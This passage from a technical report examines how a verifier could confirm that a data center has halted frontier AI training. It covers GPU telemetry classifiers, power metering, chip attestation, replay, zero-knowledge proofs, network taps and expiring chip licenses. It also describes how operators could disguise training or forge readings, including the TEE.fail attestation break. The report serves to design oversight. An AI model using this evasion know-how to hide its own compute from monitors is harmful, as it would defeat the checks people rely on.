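Kimpson's results show this problem in practice. One of his classifiers flagged at most 1.5 percent of windows while a GPU generated text. If the errors had been independent, the three-in-five rule would have produced at most about one false alarm in eight hours, but it produced three in under half an hour. His five-second windows started one second apart, so neighboring windows shared most of their data, which explains at least some of the excess. Rahman and Tajdari's windows overlap by half, so they have a milder version of the same problem. When Kimpson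 tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifier, it flagged every window in which the GPU was reading prompts, which was permitted work.

Grouping flagged chips by job is still useful when errors are correlated, because it leaves fewer cases to investigate. If 612 flagged chips all belong to one service that reads long documents, the verifier can investigate one job instead of 612 chips. It can watch that job start from a known program, see whether the flags appear, and check the storage records for new checkpoints. It shouldn't ignore the job after that, because the operator could hide training inside it. Nor should it rely only on the operator's list of which chips belong to which job. A false list could scatter the chips of a secret training run among dozens of legitimate jobs, so grouping chips by server and by the network links between them is safer.

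The 3.06 percent rate comes from a particular mix of laboratory workloads. A real site could have a much lower rate, or it could run one permitted service that the classifier flags all day. The verifier should therefore measure how often the classifier flags each permitted job, over several days and on many chips, before the order takes effect.

### Work that the tests left out

Rahman and Tajdari's largest test machine had eight GPUs, while the invented run used 16,000. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. They expect training across many servers to be distinctive too, because the servers communicate so much, but they didn't test this. All their chips came from NVIDIA. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and the accelerators made by AMD and Huawei have comparable readings, but someone would have to record examples from them and measure the error rates again. The disguises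 were written in PyTorch, a common programming framework, and an operator with its own low-level GPU software might have more control over what the counters show.

The test also left out the ordinary work of a data center serving many users at once, which is what most accelerators at the invented site would do after the halt. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a public collection of GPU power readings from fine-tuning and serving, may help. The readings were taken about every tenth of a second, and some of the serving runs replay real patterns of request traffic. A researcher could use the collection to measure how often busy serving looks like training, and whether faster readings help to tell them apart. The training it covers is fine-tuning, so it would be less useful for studying pre-training.

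Reinforcement learning is a harder case because serving the model is part of the training. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement-learning runs among their workloads. Suppose the hypothetical operator uses 12,000 accelerators to generate answers and 4,000 to update the weights. A perfect classifier would correctly label the 12,000 as doing inference. To recognize the run as training, the verifier would have to link those chips to the other 4,000. If the 4,000 were at another site, every chip at the inspected site could pass the check.

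Some systems alternate between generating answers and updating weights on the same accelerators. If they generate for nine minutes and update for one, only about two windows in 20 contain any training. Three flags in five windows might therefore never occur, even though the operator isn't trying to hide anything. Over an hour, the job would collect roughly 12 flags from its updates and three or four by mistake, compared with three or four in total for a permitted job. That difference is noticeable if the verifier knows the normal rate for that service, but otherwise easy to miss. The most similar case in the published tests is the disguise that dilutes training with inference. For reinforcement learning, network records of weight transfers may be better evidence than any reading from a single chip.

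### When the operator controls the counters

All these detection rates assume that the reported counter readings are genuine. Software on the host computer reads the counters, and an operator who controls that computer could report invented numbers, or hide training from any classifier by replaying readings recorded during permitted work.

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish developers that rent their GPUs from those that own them. A customer who secretly trains on rented GPUs can disguise the work but can't change the readings, because the cloud company controls the host computers. The method could therefore be useful to cloud companies fairly soon. A developer with its own data center can both disguise the work and change the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to it only if the chips have protected counters and sign their readings.

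The chip's power readings are fairly accurate when nobody has tampered with them. In 13 undisguised tests on a desktop computer, each extra watt that the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall socket. An independent meter should therefore roughly agree with the readings on an untampered machine, though these tests can't show a verifier whether some other machine has been tampered with.

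Monfared and colleagues avoid the counters. Besides the memory test that could help keep a model off an accelerator, they tried three tests in which a verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is secretly running other work, the answer should take longer.

One puzzle asks the GPU to search for a number whose hash is below a chosen limit. Solving it depends partly on luck, so the times vary widely, and even an average over 100 puzzles has a standard error of about 10 percent. Another is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can't speed it up, and its times are much more consistent. The third multiplies two matrices with 32,768 rows and columns each, which takes about 70 trillion operations and uses the parts of the GPU that do most AI arithmetic. An idle accelerator at the invented site would need 0.18 seconds,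 and one that gave half its capacity to another job would need about twice as long. The verifier can check the answer with a few random combinations of rows and columns, without repeating the multiplication.

When the researchers ran language model inference on the same GPU, the puzzle answers slowed down, and larger models caused longer delays. The researchers did not test training. The puzzles measure how busy a GPU is, and permitted serving also makes it busy, so a verifier can't use them to distinguish training from serving. They would be more useful for checking accelerators that the operator has declared idle. Like the memory test, the puzzles have no measured error rates, and running them continuously uses power and slows permitted work.

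The operator might also let a different GPU answer the verifier's challenge. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint, based on tiny rounding differences, that identifies the model of GPU but not the individual chip. A spare accelerator of the same model could therefore answer for one that is secretly training. To prevent this, the verifier would have to challenge all 20,000 accelerators at the same moment and set a deadline too short for chips at another site to help.

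## Measuring power draw independently

A verifier who can't trust a chip's own readings can measure the electricity going into it. Power reaches the chip through the site's grid connection, the building's switchboards, a panel, a rack and the cables to the chip's board. The verifier could meter power at any of these points. One meter at the grid connection covers the whole site but shows only the combined draw of thousands of chips. A sensor on a single chip gives much more detail, but a large site would need thousands of sensors.

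### What idle, serving and training chips draw

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports power readings taken ten times a second from servers at a US national laboratory. Each server has four H100 GPUs and two CPUs, with a combined rating of 3.52 kW. An idle GPU drew 72.5 W, about a tenth of its 700 W rating, and drew 668 to 696 W in stress tests. A whole server drew about 420 W when idle. When it answered requests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its draw rose with the request rate and levelled off at about 2.8 kW at 25 requests a second.

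Power draw was less steady during training. While 16 servers trained an image generator, their total draw ranged from about 12 to 48 kW (21 to 85 percent of their combined rated power) because the run alternated between quiet periods and bursts of generating test images.

The researchers then simulated a year at two data centers. Even with every server in use, the site that trained and fine-tuned models never drew more than about 73 percent of its rated power, while the site that served models reached 80 percent. A verifier who took a high reading as a sign of training would have suspected the wrong site. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of data centers' effects on the grid, also says that training and inference need comparable power. Total power can therefore show whether chips are off, idle or busy, but to tell training from serving, the verifier has to look at how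 the power changes from moment to moment.

### From the grid connection to the rack

The utility already meters the grid connection for billing, so a regulator can get the readings from it without entering the site. A rival state would need the host government to share them, or would have to estimate power use from satellite and thermal images. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that training, measured hour by hour, resembles a large industrial load with fairly steady demand. Billing data can therefore show that a site went from full load to almost nothing, but not what it was computing before.

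A short drop in power is weak evidence of a stop. According to the review, scheduling events can take a facility from nearly full load toward its idle level of 20 to 25 percent within seconds, and the load recovers just as quickly. The idle share is higher than a single GPU's, probably because networks, storage and fans keep running.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes how power is distributed below the grid connection at a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 GPUs. The site has five buildings of about 30 MW each, in which each main switchboard handles about 3 MW, each panel up to 197.5 kW and each GPU rack about 50 kW. Meta can take readings from its most critical equipment every three seconds. It found that the racks' power supplies consistently overstate consumption, so it corrects their readings against the more accurate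 sensors in the panels. A verifier could use the same comparison to check an operator's rack readings, but would need access to the building to install its own meter.

For sites with 700 W accelerators, Meta's planning figures are 16 accelerators and 17.7 kW per rack. With those figures, a panel the size of Meta's could feed 11 racks, or 22 servers, at the hypothetical site. The verifier would need about 114 panel meters to cover all 2,500 servers.

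### A site that is off and a site that still serves

At full load, the invented site's accelerators draw 14 MW, so a meter with a 1 percent error could be off by 0.14 MW. An accelerator draws 72.5 W when idle and 700 W at full power, so starting one adds 627.5 W to the reading. The meter could therefore miss about 223 accelerators going from idle to full power.

The table compares this case with two stricter orders. The hidden job is a private copy of the model on two servers. The 50 kW for lighting, locks and other equipment is an assumption, and the other rows include only the accelerators.

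| State of the site | Expected load | 1 percent meter error | Added by the hidden copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut to every server | 50 kW | 0.5 kW | 11.2 kW |
| Servers on, accelerators idle | 1.45 MW | 14.5 kW | 10 kW |
| Serving at full load | 14 MW | 140 kW | Nothing, if it replaces permitted work |

If the power is cut, the hidden copy adds 22 times the meter's error, so a single meter at the grid connection would reveal it. If the accelerators are left idle, that meter could miss the copy, but the panel meters would not. An idle panel with 22 servers draws roughly 16 kW. Vercellino and colleagues cite a measured peak of 8.4 kW for an eight-GPU H100 server, the same size as the invented site's servers. Two busy servers would therefore roughly double the panel's reading.

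More precise meters don't solve the problem at a site that still serves users, because permitted demand varies by much more than the meter's error. In the simulated serving site, at 60 percent average use, the standard deviation of power was 15 percent of the site's rating. The same variation at the invented site would be 2.1 MW, about the power drawn by 3,300 working accelerators. The verifier could try to predict power from the number of requests, but would then be relying on the operator's request log.

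### Finding the rhythm of training

A large training run alternates between calculation and communication, which creates a rhythm in a facility's total power draw. Kimpson and colleagues designed a way to detect this rhythm with one meter for the whole facility. Testing for a fixed frequency works poorly because a real run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested. In their simulations, such a test detected the rhythm in 98 percent of recordings when it was steady, but in only 23 percent when its frequency wandered by 0.4 cycles per second.

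Their own detector follows the rhythm as it drifts. It takes five minutes of readings, cuts them into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds, and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for the path through the pieces that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping far from one piece to the next. Training usually produces a path with a high score. Serving rarely does, because the changing mix of requests spreads the fluctuations over many frequencies. The method, called Viterbi tracking, is borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research.

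With the threshold set for a 1 percent false alarm rate, the detector recognized at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings of undisguised training. Of the eight kinds of disguise the researchers simulated, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73 percent of the recordings. Over a full day, though, the verifier would detect at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. The disguise didn't slow the chips, but in small-scale tests it made training need 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same quality. That would stretch the hypothetical operator's 18-day run to between 35 and 66 days.

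All the power recordings were simulated, and in most of them one training run used 90 percent of the computing capacity. The invented operator's run on 16,000 accelerators is similar, but fine-tuning on two servers would be far too small to stand out. Other equipment with a regular cycle, such as a chip's power controller, can also set off the detector.

The detector would also need adjusting for the invented run. Each step takes at least 3.75 seconds, so the steps repeat at most 0.27 times per second, just below the range the detector searches. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a verifier could extend the range downward by using longer pieces.

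A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. Meta's existing rack readings would not be good enough. The power supplies average over a full second, which cancels out a once-a-second rhythm, and Meta logs the readings only every few seconds. A verifier should expect to install its own meters instead of relying on the operator's power records.

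### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power at the chip, using a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. They sampled the current ten million times a second, for five seconds per recording. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI states, from sorting numbers to idling. Another 680 recordings cover disguised training of the same models.

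A classifier sorted the ordinary recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even though its training data did not include the models used in the test. The very fast sampling was unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 readings a second.

The table gives the results for disguised training. The detection ranges are 95 percent intervals over the 17 models, and the slowdowns come from four of them.

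| Class of disguise | Loss of training speed | Detected with no examples of disguise | Detected after learning from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing light fine-tuning with inference | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra detection rule | 34–69% | 90–100% | 98–100% |

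Light fine-tuning was the hardest to detect, as it was for the telemetry classifier. The update took only about 1 percent of each recording, too little to change the averages that the classifier uses. The extra rule checks for the short, deep dip in current during the update. The researchers chose its threshold so that it added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, so the lack of false alarms there is only weak evidence that it would add none elsewhere.

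The probe responds only to changes faster than about 34 cycles a second, so it can't measure a chip's steady power draw or how much energy a job has used. A verifier would need an ordinary meter for that.

The test conditions were also far from a working data center's. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, and their inference recordings cover only the stage when the model reads prompts, not when it writes answers. The classifier's false alarms in Kimpson's tests suggest that it doesn't transfer well to other equipment, even for the prompt reading it had learned to recognize. Every training recording included at least one complete optimizer update. The invented run makes an update about every four seconds, so a five-second recording would usually include one, but a run with longer steps would need longer recordings.

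If a verifier has too few probes to cover every server, the operator can see which servers have them and use the others. The invented operator's large run needed 2,000 of its 2,500 servers, so probes on 501 servers would ensure that the run used at least one probed server. To ensure the same for a secret job on two servers, the verifier would have to probe 2,499. Probes are therefore practical for checking on a large run but expensive for finding a small job.

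### Estimating the amount of training

A meter that reads steady power can also give a rough estimate of how much training a chip has done. This would help in enforcing a cap on the size of a run, or in estimating how much training could have gone unnoticed since an order to stop. In 2026, a researcher tested the idea on two V100s, which are older NVIDIA GPUs, using 88 small training configurations. The basic estimator subtracts idle consumption and fixed overhead from the energy used during a job, then divides the rest by the energy per operation.

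The researcher calibrated the estimator on two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits. The simple formula had a median error of 12.9 percent when it used power alone. Adding readings of memory use and traffic between the GPUs raised the error to 15.1 percent. A small neural network that used all the readings reduced it to 10.4 percent.

The researcher then tried to make the estimates too low, as a dishonest operator might. The strongest disguise raised the median error to about 25 percent, and the worst single estimate was 41 percent below the true amount. The neural network was the most accurate version on honest work but also the easiest to fool. The power readings came from the boards' own sensors, so these figures hold only if the operator hasn't falsified the readings. Power readings alone worked reasonably well, which is encouraging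 for outside meters, but the experiment didn't use any.

Each accelerator at the hypothetical site does 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 627.5 W more than when idle. A trillion operations therefore take 1.57 joules, and a run of 10^25 operations takes about 4.4 GWh. If an estimate could be 41 percent too low, a run of 10^25 operations might be estimated at 5.9 × 10^24, so a verifier enforcing a limit of 10^25 would have to investigate any estimate above 5.9 × 10^24. At a site that also serves users, the verifier would first have to subtract the energy used for serving.

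The same calculation shows how much computing could go undetected at a site whose accelerators are supposed to be idle. The 14.5 kW error at the grid meter could hide 23 working accelerators, which would need about 35 years to complete a run of 10^25 operations. The meter can therefore rule out a new pre-training run of that size, though not a private copy of the model.

### Batteries, generators and dummy loads

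Many operators have a legitimate reason to remove the power fluctuations that a verifier wants to measure. When thousands of chips pause and resume together, the swings in demand can destabilize the grid. *EasyRider* reports that some new data-center projects have been rejected because of this. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes recommendations for grid-connection rules that would limit these swings. A verifier therefore can't treat equipment that smooths power draw as a sign of cheating.

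How much of the training rhythm remains visible in the power draw depends on the equipment used to smooth it. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) discusses site batteries, voltage-control equipment and the backup power supplies that data centers already have, which can smooth the load cheaply. Some of this equipment leaves much of the rhythm visible. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that one common type of site battery system can compensate for only 40 to 60 percent of the fluctuations, depending on the grid.

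*EasyRider* (2026) proposes stronger smoothing, with batteries and filters in each rack. When a rack's power suddenly falls by 80 percent, its draw from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. If this equipment behaved like a simple filter with a 10-second time constant, a 5 MW swing once a second would shrink to about 80 kW at the grid meter. Serving fluctuations at the same frequency would shrink by the same factor, so a very precise meter might still detect the swing, but an ordinary meter's noise could hide it.

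Smoothing doesn't require batteries. Ardestani and colleagues describe software that runs a meaningless calculation on each GPU when the real work pauses, drawing up to about 800 W, and scales it back when the work resumes. They report that on a site-sized training cluster, it completely removed the training pulses and reduced performance by less than 3 percent.

This result casts doubt on the claim by Kimpson and colleagues that hiding from a power meter is expensive. However, one of their simulated disguises did fill in the low-power phase, and their detector still found the training. Meta didn't test whether a faint rhythm remained. Someone needs to run the detector on recordings from a real, smoothed site before an agreement relies on it. The current probe would need a similar test, since its recordings contain no dummy loads of this kind.

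A verifier can reduce the problem by placing its meters between the batteries and the chips. If software does the smoothing, the verifier could have the operator switch off the dummy load in a few randomly chosen racks at a time, which should be too small a change to disturb the grid. Dummy loads also make total power less informative, because an operator could replace the meaningless work with real training and the reading would hardly change. But they only add power, so they can't conceal a job at a site that is supposed to be off.

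Batteries and generators can hide servers' power draw if the only meter is at the grid connection. The invented site's servers would drain a 10 MWh battery in less than half an hour, but the same battery could run two servers for about 25 days. Vercellino and colleagues describe how automatic switches in data centers can move large loads off the grid after a disturbance. In Virginia in 2024, such switches cut grid demand by 1.5 GW within 82 seconds. At the grid meter, that could look like a mass shutdown even if many of the servers kept running on backup power.

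To confirm that a site is off, the verifier therefore has to meter every source of power, including generators, and check how much charge the batteries hold. On a large site, the verifier can also check fuel deliveries. At roughly a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, running all 2,500 servers would take about 126,000 liters a day, or several tanker loads. Running two servers would take about 100 liters a day, which a van could carry.

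## Making chips attest to what they run

An outside meter reveals little about which program a chip is running. The chip's own readings are more detailed, but the operator can falsify them. A verifier could trust them more if the chip signed each one with a key the operator couldn't access. A statement signed this way is called an attestation.

### A challenge and a signed reply

The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip at the factory and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures. When the chip starts up, a small built-in program computes a hash of the firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) before letting it run. The chip stores this hash, called a measurement, where later software can't overwrite it.

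The verifier then sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number and the measurement together and sends them back. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, confirms that the number is the one it sent, and checks that the measurement is on a list of approved firmware. If the operator records a valid reply on Monday and loads unapproved firmware on Tuesday, the recording will fail Tuesday's check because it contains Monday's number, and the operator can't forge a new reply without the key.

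A valid reply shows that a particular chip had booted approved firmware before it signed. It doesn't prove that the firmware is free of flaws or that the chip is where the operator says it is. It also provides no information about chips that nobody enrolled, such as those the operator bought under another company's name.

The verifier needs a complete list of chips, which attestation can't provide. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) includes monitoring the chip supply chain as one of the three parts of its plan for checking training runs. The proposal by Cankaya and colleagues to hash a data center's traffic does not cover undeclared chips.

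### What today's chips can sign

Nvidia's data-center GPUs have included attestation since the H100, as part of a feature called confidential computing. The feature is meant to keep cloud companies from reading the data of customers who rent GPUs. A verifier, however, distrusts the party whose program is running, and confidential computing helps that party keep the program private. To learn what the program is, the verifier needs the operator to run it in a protected virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the host computer. The host's processor can measure the virtual machine's starting contents and sign the measurement.

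| What the verifier wants to know | Recent Nvidia data-center GPUs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip this is | Signed identity | Assurance that nobody else has the key |
| Which firmware it runs | Signed measurement | A list of approved firmware that both sides accept |
| Which program and weights it runs | Only through the host processor's attestation | Protection against an operator with physical access |
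| How busy it has been | Readings without a signature | Signed counters, or a log that software can't edit |
| Whether it stops without permission | Nothing | A licensing circuit in the chip |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes ways to add the missing functions, from new software to a separate "guarantee processor" that shares a secure enclosure with the accelerator. One of its examples is counting the operations that many accelerators perform together, which would help enforce a cap on the size of a training run. But Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that designing, manufacturing, certifying and installing chips fit for verification would take six to ten years. Anyone enforcing an order before then has to work with the chips that operators already own.

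### A break-in for under $1,000

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the host processors that confidential computing depends on. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The Intel and AMD processors they attacked always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including ones that sign attestations. They could then make a program appear to be running under Nvidia's confidential computing when it was not.

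Intel and AMD replied that their protections weren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. That position may satisfy a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its building, but it doesn't help a verifier much, because the suspect owns the building and can spend months alone with a server. Until the hardware improves, a verifier who relies on attestation probably has to guard the machines as well.

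Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect existing commercial designs to be too weak for international use. Their makers assume less capable attackers and rush chips to market, and buyers usually can't judge how secure the chips are. Aarne and Petrie would prefer a design that rival states develop together, or at least review line by line, so that nobody can hide a weakness in it.

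A rival state also has to trust whoever installs the keys. China, for example, might suspect Nvidia of giving an American operator spare keys for forging replies. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending every output through two security processors, one from each side, and locking the device if the results differ. Each state could then rely on its own processor, though both would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs.

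Factory checks are more likely to catch mass tampering than tampering with a few chips. If inspectors took apart one finished device in a thousand, as Aarne and Petrie propose, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. If only 16 chips were compromised, enough to run the invented model, the chance would be 1.6 percent.

### Saved snapshots of the weights

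A signed reply describes the chip's present state, but the verifier may also want to know what the chip was doing last month. Under Shavit's 2023 plan, each chip's firmware would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The operator would keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the operator for a transcript that explains each snapshot. The two sides would then check that retraining from the transcript leads to the logged weights.

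Shavit offered this as a design with unsolved problems and warned that it couldn't cover many of the AI chips already sold. It would also miss small training runs.

Snapshots would be easier to interpret after a halt than during ordinary business. A model that only serves users keeps the same weights all day, so each snapshot should match a permitted model. The hypothetical training run changed its weights about every four seconds, so no two snapshots taken an hour apart would match. Light fine-tuning that adds new weights and leaves the originals unchanged could evade this test unless the firmware also logged the added weights.

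Smaller jobs take more inspections to find. If every chip that took part in a job has the evidence in its log, inspecting two random accelerators at the invented site gives a 96 percent chance of finding a job that ran on 16,000 of them. A 95 percent chance takes about 300 inspections for a job on 200 accelerators and about 3,400 for a job on 16.

### Repeating random samples of the work

Rinberg and colleagues proposed a system that catches leaked weights by replay, a form of recomputation. A verifier can use the same method to test whether the operator's account of its work is true. The method suits serving well because the verifier can recompute one reply without recomputing any others.

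Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines recomputation with an account of the site's resources. Even if every sampled reply matches when recomputed, the verifier still has to check whether the declared work was enough to keep the accelerators busy.

Training is harder to sample because each step depends on the one before. The invented run takes about 417,000 steps. If the operator falsified 1 percent of them, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false step. Repeating 300 steps would take only 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.07 percent of the run's computing. But the verifier would need the weights and the optimizer's data from just before each step, and the operator saves those only once an hour. Starting every check from the last hourly checkpoint would mean repeating half an hour of training on average,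 so the 300 checks would use more than a third as much computing as the run.

### The dispute over exact replay

Engineers disagree about whether an operator could make the work of a whole fleet of chips exactly repeatable. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. To get an exact match, the operator has to control that order everywhere, including in the math libraries, the network software, the compiler and every piece of custom GPU code. Critics point out that some of this code is closed-source, and that any software update might break the match without anyone noticing. They expect the restrictions to slow ordinary work so much that companies would move it to unmonitored chips.

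Supporters of replay answer that serving software often gives repeatable results already. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* supports replay. Repeatability also makes reinforcement learning more stable, which gives developers their own reason to want it. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reportedly use repeatable software in production training, and Thinking Machines puts the overhead at about 5 percent. In one public exchange over Cankaya's design, a critic conceded the point for serving but not for training.

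The measurements so far roughly support that division. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. However, large models often need tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculations among several GPUs that must then exchange results. With current software, making that exchange repeatable cuts its bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. The researchers propose custom software to fix this. Exact replay therefore looks practical for serving with known software, but nobody has shown that it works for training on thousands of chips.

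False alarms could cause as much trouble as the slowdown. If a bug caused one in 10,000 legitimate steps to fail to match, a verifier making 300 checks a day would see a false alarm about once a month. An operator could pass off a real violation as a false alarm, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Anthropic's FlashProve verifies individual replies with zero-knowledge proofs, which keep the weights secret. Proving training this way takes much more computing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run takes around 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. At that rate, proving the invented site's 18-day run would take about 25,000 years on the same accelerators. VeriLoRA, a more recent system, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of light fine-tuning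 on a 13-billion-parameter model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of this overhead by proving only small, randomly chosen parts of the calculation. Before training, the operator would publish hashes of its data, model design and starting weights. During training, the accelerators would publish hashes of selected intermediate results, and separate devices would hash the traffic between servers. The auditor would then pick a step, and the operator would repeat it from stored weights. A proof program would check that the repeated values match the published hashes and that a random sample of the arithmetic is correct, without showing the auditor the values.

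The researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent overhead to training, not counting the overhead of producing the proofs. At the hypothetical site, that would lengthen the run by nine hours to two days. They haven't measured the overhead at full scale, they list 13 open problems, and they think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. The operator would keep the weights from the last 100 steps, which at the hypothetical site would take up 100 TB and cover a little over six minutes of training. A later challenge would require either much more storage or repeating the training from an older checkpoint.

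The design covers only the pre-training of models that use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August. Such proofs would be most useful when an order permits some training, because an operator could prove that a run had stayed within its limit.

### Taps on the network cables

A verifier who doesn't trust the chips can watch the cables between them instead. A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it. The gateway Cankaya and colleagues propose for a data center's outside links relies on such taps. The gateway's hashes would keep the operator from changing its account of what crossed a link, even if the operator controls every server behind that link.

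Taps on the links inside the data center would detect training more directly, because training servers have to pool their corrections. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that these taps would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent as much as the whole data center. The internal links carry so much data that the taps would probably have to record random samples. A cheaper option is a network card that signs a record of its traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this option more vulnerable than a tap to firmware and supply-chain tampering, but operators could use it on existing clusters.

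Neither device records traffic between GPUs in the same server. A compressed copy of the invented model fits in one server, so the taps would record only the requests and replies going in and out. These would look like any other text until the verifier asked the operator to reproduce some of them.

A verifier can also prevent training by having the operator remove the fast links between groups of servers and limiting the speed of the remaining links. The hypothetical run pools 2 TB of corrections about every four seconds. At 10 MB a second, which may be enough for a group of servers handling text, sending those corrections once would take more than two days. An operator could try to get around the limit by compressing the corrections and exchanging them only every few dozen steps. These methods have worked for smaller models, but there is little evidence about how they perform at frontier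 scale.

### Licenses that run out

So far, every check has required the verifier to show that something isn't happening. An expiring license changes this, because an enrolled chip can't run unless its license keeps being renewed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that work this way and suggests them for cases where the risks are high or the operator is less trusted. To enforce a halt, the authority that issues the licenses stops renewing them.

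*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how a chip could check its license. A circuit in the chip generates a random number, which the operator sends to the authority. The authority sends back a signed license containing that number. The circuit checks the signature and lets the chip work until the license expires, and then the chip needs a new license with a new number. This is attestation in reverse, because the chip issues the challenge and the authority answers it. An old license fails because it contains an old number. Petrie proposes putting thousands of these circuits in each accelerator so that an attacker with physical access couldn't unlock the chip by defeating one of them.

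Shorter licenses make a halt faster but leave less time to fix the licensing system if it fails. With a 24-hour license, the hypothetical training run could complete another 5.5 percent of its work after the last renewal. With a one-hour license, it could complete only about 0.2 percent. But if the authority's computers then failed for an afternoon, every accelerator at the site would stop, including those doing permitted work. Whoever held the authority's signing key could also unlock or stop all the chips at once, so requiring signatures from several parties would be safer.

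A simple license doesn't restrict the kind of work an accelerator does. If the authority renewed licenses for only 4,000 of the site's 20,000 accelerators, the operator could use those 4,000 for serving or finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about 72 days. An order that allows serving but forbids training would still need one of the other checks.

Existing accelerators don't have Petrie's circuits, but the parts are standard and he expects ordinary chip factories to be able to make them. If installed computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, and all new chips needed licenses, older chips would make up about 6 percent of total computing power after two years. Manufacturers may resist. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would be dangerous because hackers and hostile states could exploit them.

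### A halt that either country can order

Plan A, the proposal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would deliberately give that power to a rival government. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the group wants the US and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 under what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes this as a version of MAIM, an earlier proposal in which states deter each other's dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

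Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the plan's rules for chips. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them, and the data centers that house the chips would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centers that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, the chips would have cryptographic software that would let either the US or China halt them at any time.

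Letting each government halt the other's chips would greatly reduce how much a verifier has to prove. If China suspected an American data center of training in secret, it could halt the chips first and argue about the evidence afterwards. But it could also halt them during a trade dispute, cutting off companies and hospitals that depended on permitted models. The US could retaliate in kind, which should discourage frivolous halts but might also turn one mistake into two shutdowns. If each government had a 5 percent chance in any year of ordering a halt by mistake, the chance that at least one of them did would be almost 10 percent. Requiring both governments to agree would prevent most such mistakes, but it would also let a cheating country veto its own halt.

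Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in letting one bloc design the processor that checks the other's licenses. The designing bloc could plant flaws that let it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. To limit abuse, Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring a group of approvers to agree on any change to the rules, and keeping a basic set of rules as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights.

Many critics of Plan A object to surveillance, and some have called it a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that the US already regulates medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and a database of sales, and that most people hardly notice. The rules would cover chips like the H100, which he prices at $40,000, but not phones or laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones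 and computers in the world.

Alexander is persuasive about ordinary users today. The future is less certain, because the plan suggests taxing or redesigning consumer chips if their production seems likely to reach about twice its current level. It would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, which Alexander admits is a real loss of freedom. The comparison with medicines also doesn't cover the plan's most unusual rule, since no foreign government can close an American pharmacy.

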